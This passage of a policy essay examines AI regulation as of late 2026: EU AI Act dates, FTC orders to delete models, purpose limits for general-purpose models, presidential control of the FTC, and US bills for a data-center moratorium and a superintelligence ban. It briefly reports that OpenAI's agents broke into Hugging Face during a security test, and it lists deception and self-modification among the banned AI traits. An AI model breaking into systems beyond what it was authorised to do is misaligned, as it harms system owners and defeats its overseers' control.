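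Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier object that a count of operations can't replace a judgment about discrimination or inequality. They are right about the harms they have in mind. The hospital's voice model would need only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations, yet an insurer could do a lot of damage with it. But lawmakers had already organized most of the AI Act around uses, and they still found they needed another test for models that could be used for almost anything. That need is evidence against relying only on purpose limits, although the test they chose is crude.

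### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus delayed much of the AI Act but left existing duties in place, as the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the dates for the new bans and most high-risk uses.

| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Eight original bans | February 2025 |
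| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot | August 2026 |
| Two new bans | December 2, 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and policing | December 2, 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2028 |

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's example of an insurer shows how much the delay matters. The AI Act treats assessing people for life and health insurance as a high-risk use, so an insurer may do it if it meets certain requirements, but those requirements don't apply for another year. The special powers to see training data and source code also have little to apply to until then, because they concern high-risk systems. The EU is now enforcing a list of bans and a set of rules for general-purpose models,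 but most of the detailed regulation of particular uses has not begun.

### American orders to delete models

The United States has no general law like the GDPR, but the FTC can act against companies that deceive people about their data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, to destroy the algorithms it had built with data from Facebook users. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes this as the first order of its kind. Earlier orders had let companies keep what they had made from the data.

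Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' pictures to train face recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company had misled customers about their control over face recognition and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, which became final in May 2021, gave the company 30 days to delete those photos and 90 days to delete any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from Ever's users.

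Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury and file a compliance report a year later. For 20 years, the FTC could demand further records, interview employees who agreed to talk, and pose as a customer. These are substantial powers, but the order did not require an outside expert to search the company's computers for remaining copies.

The FTC agreed to publish the compliance report after a privacy group asked, according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*. The company had closed the app in 2020 and renamed itself Paravision by the time it filed the report in 2022. In the report, Paravision addresses the deletion requirement in one sentence, confirming that it sent the sworn statements on time.

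According to the same report, Paravision was still selling face recognition. The company said it had trained the software on public datasets, pictures of consenting employees and images from foreign suppliers who had promised to obtain consent. It was willing to sell to police, defense and intelligence agencies if it believed that adequate laws or procedures governed the use. The order punished the company for how it got its data but did not stop it from building the same kind of product again, so it did little for anyone who objects to face recognition itself.

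WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, marketed a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that WW and its subsidiary collected children's information without their parents' permission. In March 2022 a court approved a settlement that required the companies to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms they had derived from it. They again had 90 days to comply and had to swear that they had done so, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Childrens Personal Information* (2022).

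The case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, is closer to a true purpose limit. From 2012 to 2020 the company used face recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters. The system produced thousands of false matches, and employees followed, searched and publicly accused innocent customers. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that would forbid Rite Aid to use face recognition for surveillance for five years. Rite Aid also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies to do the same.

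Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify compliance every year, and independent assessors had to review how the company protected personal information. That gave the FTC more outside checking than it had at Everalbum, although the assessors were responsible for reviewing data security and didn't have to confirm that the algorithms had been deleted. In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, Christina Lee argues that deleting a model because its use is harmful is a different remedy from deleting one because of how a company obtained the data. She also argues that officials often order deletion where it is inappropriate.

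The usual wording of these orders would be drastic if applied to the largest models. A company would have to destroy an entire model if any fraction of its training data was unlawful, which Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule. The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its articles. Critics who want these models gone might welcome that, but Wilf-Townsend thinks courts should consider how much the data contributed to the model and what would be lost by destroying it. Even if the newspaper got everything it asked for, OpenAI could train a replacement on licensed text.

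No court had ruled on the remedy when Wilf-Townsend wrote, because the FTC had obtained its orders through settlements. The agency has also become less interested in the remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The FTC's settlement the same day with the dating companies OkCupid and Match required no deletion, nor did its $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy.

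### Why general-purpose models are harder

The FTC's orders against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid all concerned software with an identifiable task, such as matching faces. A general-purpose model has no such task, and a developer who states its purpose as "helping users" rules out almost no uses. The second step of Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's procedure would also produce an endless list because, much as Gebru argues about testing, the developer would have to consider everything anyone might ask the model to do.

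A narrower stated purpose would not necessarily help. Researchers first tested the transformer design mainly on translation. A developer could honestly describe a new model as a translation tool and then find that it also writes code, or could use that description to hide a more ambitious project. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier warn that a company might similarly claim a specific purpose to keep its product out of the AI Act's high-risk category.

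Timing is another difficulty. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier observe that the AI Act applies only when a company puts a model on the market, not during training. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, before any customer had chosen a use for them. A company can also keep its best model to itself and use it to write software or design the next model. Inspectors who wait for a product to reach the market would be too late to prevent these dangers.

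A purpose limit can apply before a company sells a model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rules would apply from the start of training, and a law could also require a company to justify internal uses. But inspectors would then have to visit laboratories and learn about models that nobody outside the company had seen. This is still civilian inspection of firms, so it is consistent with what the critics ask for, but it goes beyond regulating products.

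Finally, a trained model is a file that people can copy. If a company publishes it, the stated purpose binds everyone who downloads it, but a regulator can't enforce that against thousands of anonymous users, and a thief has even less reason to respect it. Hosted access reduces this risk by keeping the file in one place. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier are right to want a decision before release, because a later deletion order can't recover the copies.

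### Refusing to license general-purpose models

The critics can reply that if nobody can say what a general-purpose model is for, nobody can test it properly, and regulators should refuse to license it. AI Now has not made this demand, but it follows naturally from Gebru's argument. The enforcement it would require depends on which activity needs the license.

| Activity that needs a license | What officials have to find | What could escape them |
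|---|---|---|
| Selling a general-purpose model | Products and sellers | Training and internal use |
| Using one, even inside a company | Models running at companies | Training, secret use and stored copies |
| Training one | Training runs and what they are for | Secret and foreign training |

A ban on sales would be the easiest to enforce, and it could also limit the training of new models. Developers sell access to their models to pay for training, and investors expect those sales to grow. If the United States and the EU both refused to license sales, much of the money for the next large model would probably disappear. Neither government would need to register chips or sign a treaty with China first.

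But companies could still earn money from what a model produced, such as software or drug designs, without selling access to the model. Governments might also become the main customers. A ban with a national security exemption like the AI Act's could push developers toward military and intelligence work, nearly the opposite of what Khlaaf and other critics want. The critics would have to insist that the ban cover the state too.

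A critic who wants nobody to build AGI would have to go further and require a license for training, which would be a binding limit on development even if she didn't call it one. As with a compute threshold, civilian inspectors could enforce it at a few known American companies, but stopping foreign laboratories would take an international agreement.

Her version would be more intrusive in one respect. Officials can enforce a compute threshold mostly by counting operations, but to enforce a purpose limit on training they have to find out what a computation is for by reading the code, examining the data and testing what the model can do.

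Regulators could make this manageable by inspecting only large training runs, but then they would need a compute threshold to define "large". Smaller general-purpose models would escape inspection during training, although a ban on unlicensed sales could still keep them off the market. Someone mainly worried about unreliable chatbots in hospitals might accept that compromise. It would be less satisfactory to someone who thinks no company or government should have a general-purpose model, even one it never sells.

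## Whether distrust of security agencies extends to other regulators

Civilian officials would handle most efforts to break up AI companies or limit what their products may do. In the United States, those officials increasingly answer to the president, as the intelligence agencies do. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and in October President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the FTC's chairman in charge of a new AI task force. Critics who reject security agencies because they distrust the president therefore need to explain why they would trust the antitrust lawyers who work under him.

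Whether the critics' distrust extends to other regulators depends on why they reject security agencies. They have given several reasons, most of which have little to do with who is president.

### The race with China as a shield for companies

The AI Now Institute has complained since 2019 that technology companies use competition with China to escape regulation, and its *US China AI Race* collects examples. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In 2021 an industry lobby published a paper on the national security dangers of several antitrust bills, and twelve former security officials followed with a similar letter. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies.

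The companies kept using competition with China as an argument. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on Trump's AI Action Plan and cited that competition as a reason for every proposal, including looser copyright rules. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* reports that Meta spent over $85 million on a group whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

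This is good evidence that companies make the argument, but weaker evidence that it works. Eight Democratic members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 told California's governor they were worried about the state's "innovation economy", which is an ordinary business objection.

Security arguments have also cost some companies money. The AI Now Institute (2025) describes export controls as part of an industrial policy that serves the dominant AI firms, but it also calls the AI race a "double-edged sword" because the controls close a huge market to Nvidia. AI Now's strong objection to companies that invoke security to avoid rules therefore does not apply to a security rule that restrains those companies.

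### Safety standards and military use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that talk of an arms race lowers the standard of safety. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. Starr thought experts should estimate a technology's risks, while a democratic society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people.

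Engineers turn such limits into testable targets. On one common scale, a protective system at the highest level may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed, and one at the lowest level as often as once in ten. AI companies instead promise that their models will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what counts as one or how often it might happen. Khlaaf and Myers West object that this lets the companies decide how much risk everyone else must bear.

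Khlaaf and Myers West's main military example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department set up to work out how to evaluate generative AI. It ended with the creation of a new unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". They show that the department changed its approach to testing, but they do not trace any particular accident to the change. They would hold military AI to the stricter engineering standards that the armed forces already apply to other equipment, so in this case they trust the security state's older rules more than the AI industry's newer ones.

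Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that security policy focused on the wrong danger. Officials worried that AI would help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while armies were already using AI for surveillance and to choose targets. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had reached that threshold, so the requirement missed nearly all existing military uses.

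Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that their best-known examples, the Israeli targeting systems Gospel and Lavender, are not general-purpose models. But they also describe a proposal to use pictures from OpenAI's DALL-E to help Pentagon computers recognize targets, and a contractor that advertised automatic targeting reports.

The military business has grown since then. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The following February the department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department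 within days.

The dispute is the best evidence for the critics' suspicion, because officials used a security power to punish a company for limiting surveillance. It also suggests that a government with more control over AI companies might push them to remove restrictions instead of adding them.

### Do chip controls aim at the right danger?

Critics also doubt that controls on computing power prevent the harms cited to justify them. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that a small model built for one military task can be more useful as a weapon than a huge chatbot. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than Nvidia's H200 chip. Someone in China has compiled images for training software to find the radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. A limit on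 very large training runs would not affect the Ukrainian models or the Chinese dataset.

These examples show that chip controls are incomplete, but not that they are useless. A general model can be dangerous in ways that a target detector is not, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated when they broke into Hugging Face. Gupta and Reddie, who write as specialists in security policy, propose testing what AI systems can do as weapons and using the results to update export controls. Such tests would require more access to a company's models than counting its chips does.

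The case for export controls is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. Chips are physical goods that a few companies make, so a government can count them and block shipments, which is much harder with data or algorithms. Ben Buchanan, who later advised President Biden, argued on these grounds that computing power gave the United States a lasting advantage. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chairman of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, calls computing power the "single most important input to winning" the competition with China.

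Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears China could overtake the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. He proposes that democracies share access to chips, keep them from rivals, and later offer those rivals the benefits of AI in exchange for political reform. Anthropic would gain from weaker Chinese competition, but someone who thinks an authoritarian government would use advanced AI to entrench itself has a reason to want chip controls whether or not Anthropic profits.

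Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) replies by pointing to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American investors in January 2025. Either DeepSeek built R1 without banned chips, so the controls did not stop innovation, or it obtained banned chips, so they did not stop smuggling. But controls can slow a rival without stopping it. The essay puts the black market for banned chips at about $1 billion and China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, so smuggling may have replaced only a small part of what Chinese companies would have bought openly.

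The critics' better argument is that the current controls may make a treaty less likely. The researcher Samm Sacks was in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. A critic who wants a worldwide limit can reasonably oppose controls meant to win a race, because they may discourage the other side from agreeing to stop.

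### When officials find new uses for a power

Function creep gives critics a reason to oppose even a well-designed register of chips. American export controls have already drifted from their original purpose. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a plan to ration advanced chips among countries, and within four months it said it would withdraw the plan, citing the burden on companies and harm to diplomacy. That December the administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame the lack of a clear definition of the danger, which meant that officials could turn a security rule into a business deal without having to show that the danger had passed.

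The best-documented cases of function creep involve information about people:

- In 2020 Singapore's government promised to use data from its TraceTogether app only to trace coronavirus infections. In January 2021 it admitted that police could demand the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then restricted police use to seven kinds of serious crime.
- In 2008 officials in Poole, an English town, used a national surveillance law to follow a family secretly for about three weeks. They wanted to know whether the family lived close enough to a school. A tribunal later ruled the surveillance unlawful.
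- In 1943 the US Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, as Margo Anderson and William Seltzer showed in 2007. Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census answers the year before.
- In 2023 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that immigration, border and Secret Service officials had broken privacy rules when they used phone-location data bought from private companies.

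These cases involve a health app, a town council and a statistics office, none of which is a security agency, so they support collecting less information rather than trusting civilian bodies with information that one would deny to spies. A list of large data centers is fairly safe by that standard, because it contains few personal details and goes out of date as companies replace their chips. But a president could still use it to find out which universities or companies depend on scarce chips and threaten their supply.

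### Maréchal's argument about the present government

In *Tech Policy Is on the Front Line of Fascism vs. Democracy* (late spring 2026), Nathalie Maréchal makes the fullest case for judging a policy by the government that would carry it out. She accuses her colleagues of assessing proposals as though the United States were still a functioning liberal democracy, and argues that policies that might be defensible elsewhere "simply aren't at this time".

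Maréchal's main example is online age checks. In principle, a website could check only whether a visitor is over 18 and then delete the evidence. But American law doesn't require this, so many companies would choose the cheapest method and keep people's identity documents or face scans. They could sell this information to data brokers, and government agencies could buy it without the subpoena they would otherwise need. She thinks the present government would use it to persecute political opponents and disfavored groups.

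Her argument is sound for policies that are acceptable only with certain safeguards, in a country where those safeguards are missing or under attack. It is strongest when the damage would be permanent, as with face scans, because people can't change their faces. A tool that located every gaming computer would raise similar concerns, as would the interviews with AI researchers that MIRI's draft treaty requires. A register of large data centers is much less like an age check because it would not link ordinary people's names to what they read.

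Maréchal's essay does not discuss AI treaties or chip registers. Antitrust poses a problem for her argument. She blames the power of technology billionaires partly on a "collective failure" to regulate commercial surveillance and break up monopolies, but she also describes American foreign policy as an arm of Silicon Valley and expects to rebuild American democracy after Trump leaves power. If she is right about the government, it is unlikely to break up its allies' companies fairly, and her preferred remedies may also have to wait.

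She thinks the existential risk is fictional, so she can accept that delay more easily than someone who wants to stop AGI soon. But a critic who considers the systems dangerous now would be accepting more danger by putting off enforcement until there is a president she likes.

### Presidential control of the FTC

The objection to the critics is hardest to answer when it concerns power rather than information. A chip register shows the president where some expensive machines are. Antitrust law lets his officials threaten a company's survival, and a company facing a break-up might agree to do what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Anyone who doesn't trust the president with a chip register should apparently trust him even less with antitrust power.

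Until recently, critics could answer that the FTC was independent. Congress had given its five commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of these grounds. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued over her removal.

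In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six U.S. Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. He argued that the FTC uses that power when it writes binding rules, investigates companies and sues them, so the president must be able to control it.

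The ruling concerns only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now likely fire the members of dozens of similar agencies at will. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that the work of such agencies includes protecting workers from discrimination and children from unsafe toys. The same day, the court protected governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, which a new AI regulator would not have.

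The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also a body of several members whom Congress tried to protect from dismissal. Trump had already fired one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025.

The majority considers presidential control more democratic because voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Critics who want the public to control AI should take that argument seriously. But an election every four years is a poor check on a single decision to spare a friendly company, especially if voters never hear about it.

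Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require an agency to have a minimum number of members, or the consent of some members from the minority party, before it acts. Either rule would help prevent abusive enforcement, but it would also make it easier to block enforcement altogether.

### Political influence over antitrust

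A recent merger case supports the concern about political antitrust. In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks, a rival maker of networking equipment, for $14 billion. The department settled in June and let the purchase go ahead. Semafor relayed a report that a senior official had overruled Gail Slater, the department's antitrust chief, after HPE hired two consultants close to the administration. Bloomberg Government's *Top DOJ Antitrust Officials Removed Over HPE-Juniper Settlement* (2025) reports that the department dismissed two of Slater's deputies in July. One of them, Roger Alford, later said publicly that lobbyists had corrupted the process.

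Slater herself left in February 2026. Senator Elizabeth Warren said "it looks like corruption". Mike Davis, one of HPE's consultants, denied that her departure helped corporate clients, and other Trump allies said it would lead to stronger enforcement, according to the Washington Examiner. Nobody has proved a bribe in the HPE case, but the sequence of events would worry anyone who hoped antitrust officials would decide cases on the evidence alone.

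Officials can also misuse antitrust law by enforcing it. The law firm Hogan Lovells observes that the Trump administration has used these laws in novel ways for some of the more partisan parts of the president's agenda. In May 2025 the FTC demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had reported on advertisements appearing beside extremist posts on Elon Musk's social network, X. In June it approved a merger between the advertising companies Omnicom and Interpublic on condition that the new company not steer clients' advertising away from publishers because of the publishers' politics. The FTC could likewise investigate AI Now, a nonprofit, for criticizing technology companies.

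The October task force, called the "Super Intelligence Force", brings civilian and security officials closer together. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the FTC's chairman will lead it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members.

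A critic can no longer assume that sending a complaint to the FTC keeps it away from the intelligence chief's agenda, although the task force does not amount to surveillance. Clayton once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, a civilian regulator, and the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the group will consult consumers, religious organizations and public interest groups as well as AI companies.

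### Who could stop an abuse?

The critics' best answer is that some powers are easier to resist than others. The comparison below assumes a president who wants to misuse each power.

| Power | Likely misuse | Who could resist without the president's help |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking up a company | Threatening a company that refuses a demand | A judge, who has to order the break-up |
| Merger review | Sparing a friend or adding political conditions | States and competitors, by suing |
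| Chip export licenses | Selling exceptions or rewarding allies | Mainly Congress |
| Chip register | Threatening owners or passing on records | Depends on the law |
| Buying personal data | Finding and tracking opponents | Almost nobody, unless Congress requires a warrant |

Courts have hindered abusive enforcement. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked the FTC's demand to Media Matters, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. In March 2026 a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic, although an appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend a related designation. That case suggests that courts can also restrain security powers, though less reliably. A law creating a chip register could give chip owners the same right to a hearing that Google has had.

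Courts are much less useful when officials do nothing. A judge reviews the settlement of a merger case like HPE's, but usually cannot make the government sue. Mondaq's *Merger Enforcement Under Trump 2.0* describes a $1.6 billion merger between the real estate companies Compass and Anywhere that the Justice Department cleared without an in-depth investigation. The Wall Street Journal reported that Compass had appealed to officials above Slater, who wanted an in-depth investigation. Because the department did not sue, there was no settlement for a judge to review.

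State attorneys general can sometimes act instead. Twelve states and the District of Columbia challenged the HPE settlement, and Snell & Wilmer's *Gales of Change* (2026) describes states stepping in as federal enforcement becomes selective. But states can lose such cases. A group of them sued in 2019 to block T-Mobile's merger with Sprint and continued after federal officials approved the deal, but a judge ruled against them in 2020. State attorneys general are also usually elected politicians, so relying on them spreads the risk of political enforcement across many offices without removing it.

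Private lawsuits don't need a government official to bring them. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, persuaded a jury in 2023 that Google's app store was an illegal monopoly, and a judge ordered Google to open it to competitors. A company like Epic can sue because it knows who harmed it and how. It would have much more trouble suing over a secret training run.

These answers work better for curbing companies than for stopping AGI. States and private plaintiffs can punish an American company for what it has done to them, but they can't negotiate with China or inspect a military laboratory. Only the federal government can do those things, so a critic who wants a worldwide limit on AGI eventually has to support giving some president more power.

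Critics have another reply that depends less on the courts. The president already has antitrust powers, so asking him to use them against Google gives him no new power, whereas a chip register would. That is a good reason to treat the two differently today, but it doesn't cover all of AI Now's program. The institute also wants more technical staff at federal agencies and new laws to separate cloud companies from AI developers, both of which would enlarge the same government's powers.

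### Which critics object to monitoring?

None of the leading AI-ethics critics has objected to all monitoring of AI companies. Khlaaf wants more of it, if independent experts do it. In a 2024 paper, she, Myers West and Whittaker even suggest extending export restrictions to data that could support military surveillance and targeting. She objects to controls that are based on computing power and ignore what armies do with personal data, so it would be unfair to call her an opponent of export controls, or even of security institutions as such.

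AI Now objects mainly to the purpose of the current controls, which it thinks strengthen the dominant companies in the name of beating China. A chip treaty that also restricted American companies would avoid much of that complaint. Bender and Hanna reject the reason for a treaty but have applauded local officials who refuse permits for data centers.

Of these critics, only Dan McQuillan distrusts civilian regulators under any president. He would replace them with workers' and people's councils. Among the others, Maréchal comes closest to a general objection, but she objects to monitoring people. She would be "very, very wary" of an internet that links everyone's activity to an official identity under any government, and would dismiss the idea completely under this one.

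## Three American attempts in 2026 to halt AI development by law

In 2026, American politicians and nonprofits tried to halt AI development with a bill against new data centers, a bill against superintelligence, and a lawsuit against five developers. None had stopped anything by early December. But their drafters had to choose who would enforce a halt and with what powers, which most AI-ethics critics have never had to do.

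All three would put civilians in charge. They differ in how many people they would affect, and none could do much about a foreign laboratory without export controls or a treaty.

### The data center moratorium

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would forbid companies to build or upgrade AI data centers anywhere in the country. Sanders introduced it in the Senate on March 25, and Ocasio-Cortez sponsored a House version. The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it doesn't define. It also covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling for individual components or can supply at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack. An inspector could check a site's power capacity and cooling without knowing what its computers were doing.

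Twenty megawatts can power roughly 14,000 H100s, assuming each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Together, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 90 days. A company could therefore train a very large model at a site just under the limit, so a lot depends on how courts read "at scale".

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that expressly ended it and met certain conditions. Those laws would have to make the government approve AI products before their release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and make AI companies share their wealth with the public. They would also have to ensure that new data centers did not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that affected communities could refuse them.

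AI Now has asked for much of this. Requiring approval before release would also suit Gebru, because a regulator that accepted her argument about testing could not approve a general-purpose model.

The Energy Department would enforce the halt on construction. It could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. Every three months it would publish a report on each data center covering 11 required items, including water use, emissions, noise and wages, none of which concerns what the data center computes. The bill sets no fines or prison terms, which may be too lenient for companies with billions of dollars in unfinished buildings. But the department would not need an intelligence agency to find a large data center, because building one takes months and happens in plain view.

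The moratorium would stop construction but not AI development. Companies could keep training models on the computers they already had, and the largest developers have far more computing power than 14,000 H100s provide. Better algorithms would also get more out of the same chips. The ban on upgrades would probably matter more as chips wore out and faster ones came on the market.

### The moratorium's export ban

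The same bill contains an export control much broader than the November rule on remote access to chips. It would require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and storage for AI data centers to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium at home. The United States has no such laws, and probably no other country does either, so the ban would at first cover Britain and Japan as well as China. The bill provides for no licenses or exceptions.

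The same hardware has many other uses, so exporters would have to find out what their customers intended to do with it. The ban also covers transfers within a foreign country, so to enforce it American officials would need to learn when, for example, one company in Malaysia sold its servers to another. They might also struggle to control chips that go directly from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer elsewhere in Asia.

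According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), the export ban is meant to stop a global race to eliminate jobs or build an AI that destroys the planet. Unlike the current controls, the bill would restrain American companies too. As with the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, a country could escape the ban by adopting the same limits. But the protocol's members agreed on their limits together, whereas Congress would set the terms, including rules on union jobs, for everyone.

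A critic who opposes all export controls could support the halt on construction and reject the export ban. That position is sensible if she mainly wants to protect Americans from higher electricity bills. But if she wants nobody to build AGI, she has to explain what would stop the companies from building their next data centers in the Persian Gulf. Leicht predicted that safety advocates would face this choice in Congress.

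The sponsors distrust parts of the security state. Ocasio-Cortez complained in the announcement that the immigration agency ICE had worked with AI companies to surveil Americans. She and Sanders still proposed an export ban, so they do not fit the third premise of the charge of inconsistency. Associated Press' *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

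### Local bans and the November votes

Local governments have had more success. By March, according to Sanders's office, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoria on data centers and 12 states were considering statewide ones. In November, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local measures CNBC counted in ten states, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Opponents cited electricity and water bills, water use and air pollution.

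These measures need hardly any new enforcement. A planning office refuses a permit, a building inspector notices if work starts anyway, and the company can appeal in court. Voters can support the measures without believing that superintelligence is possible, which helps explain why Hanna could applaud the local fights and mock Sanders's panel in the same podcast.

A company refused by one town can go to another. A hundred refusals would raise costs and cause delays, especially where electricity is scarce, but would not stop a developer from training a model in an existing data center. Most of these voters also had no chance to say whether anyone should build AGI, so counting their votes as support for a national ban would be a mistake.

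### How the superintelligence bill changed

On September 3, Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. He and Casar introduced the bill on September 23 as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

The bill had changed in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, defined superintelligence to include AI that merely matches people across a broad range of tasks. That would have covered most definitions of AGI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the introduced version requires a system to beat people in most domains or tasks.

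| | September 3 summary | Bill introduced September 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability that counts as superintelligence | Matches or exceeds people, or could easily be modified to do so | Exceeds people |
| Alternative definition | Could plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment | Could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment |
| Dangerous abilities | A new agency supervises their removal | Nobody may have a system with any of six "precursor" traits |
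| Pause on advanced AI | Until the agency has rules | Until a new department has staff and rules; covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations |
| Longest prison term | 20 years | 20 years |

The ban on precursor traits makes the narrower definition less important than it seems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists several, including the abilities to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify the system's own functions. Del Schlangen notes in the libertarian magazine Reason that another is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research.

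Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use, and he has good evidence. The sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research and hack into computers. METR also estimated in November that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was being used in research. Although the bill's title refers only to superintelligence, if a court read the traits literally, companies would have to remove these abilities from today's AI or give up their best models.

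His broader complaint is that the bill punishes developers for what a system could do rather than for harm it has done. But governments do this with other dangerous technologies. Running a nuclear reactor without a license is illegal even if it has harmed no one. The better objection is that a prison sentence should not depend on vague terms, and "deceive humans" is vague enough to cover a small chatbot that bluffs in a card game.

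### Who would enforce the superintelligence ban

The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would be a civilian body. According to the September 3 summary, it would monitor frontier systems throughout their existence, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release. Companies that broke the law could be forced to dissolve, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

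At first, the pause would affect few organizations. At the speed MIRI assumes, 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,300 H100s 90 days, and those chips cost around $40 million in 2025. But as algorithms improved, capable models would fall below the threshold unless the government lowered it. The ban on precursor traits would still apply, and enforcing it would require testing what a model can do as well as measuring how much computing it used.

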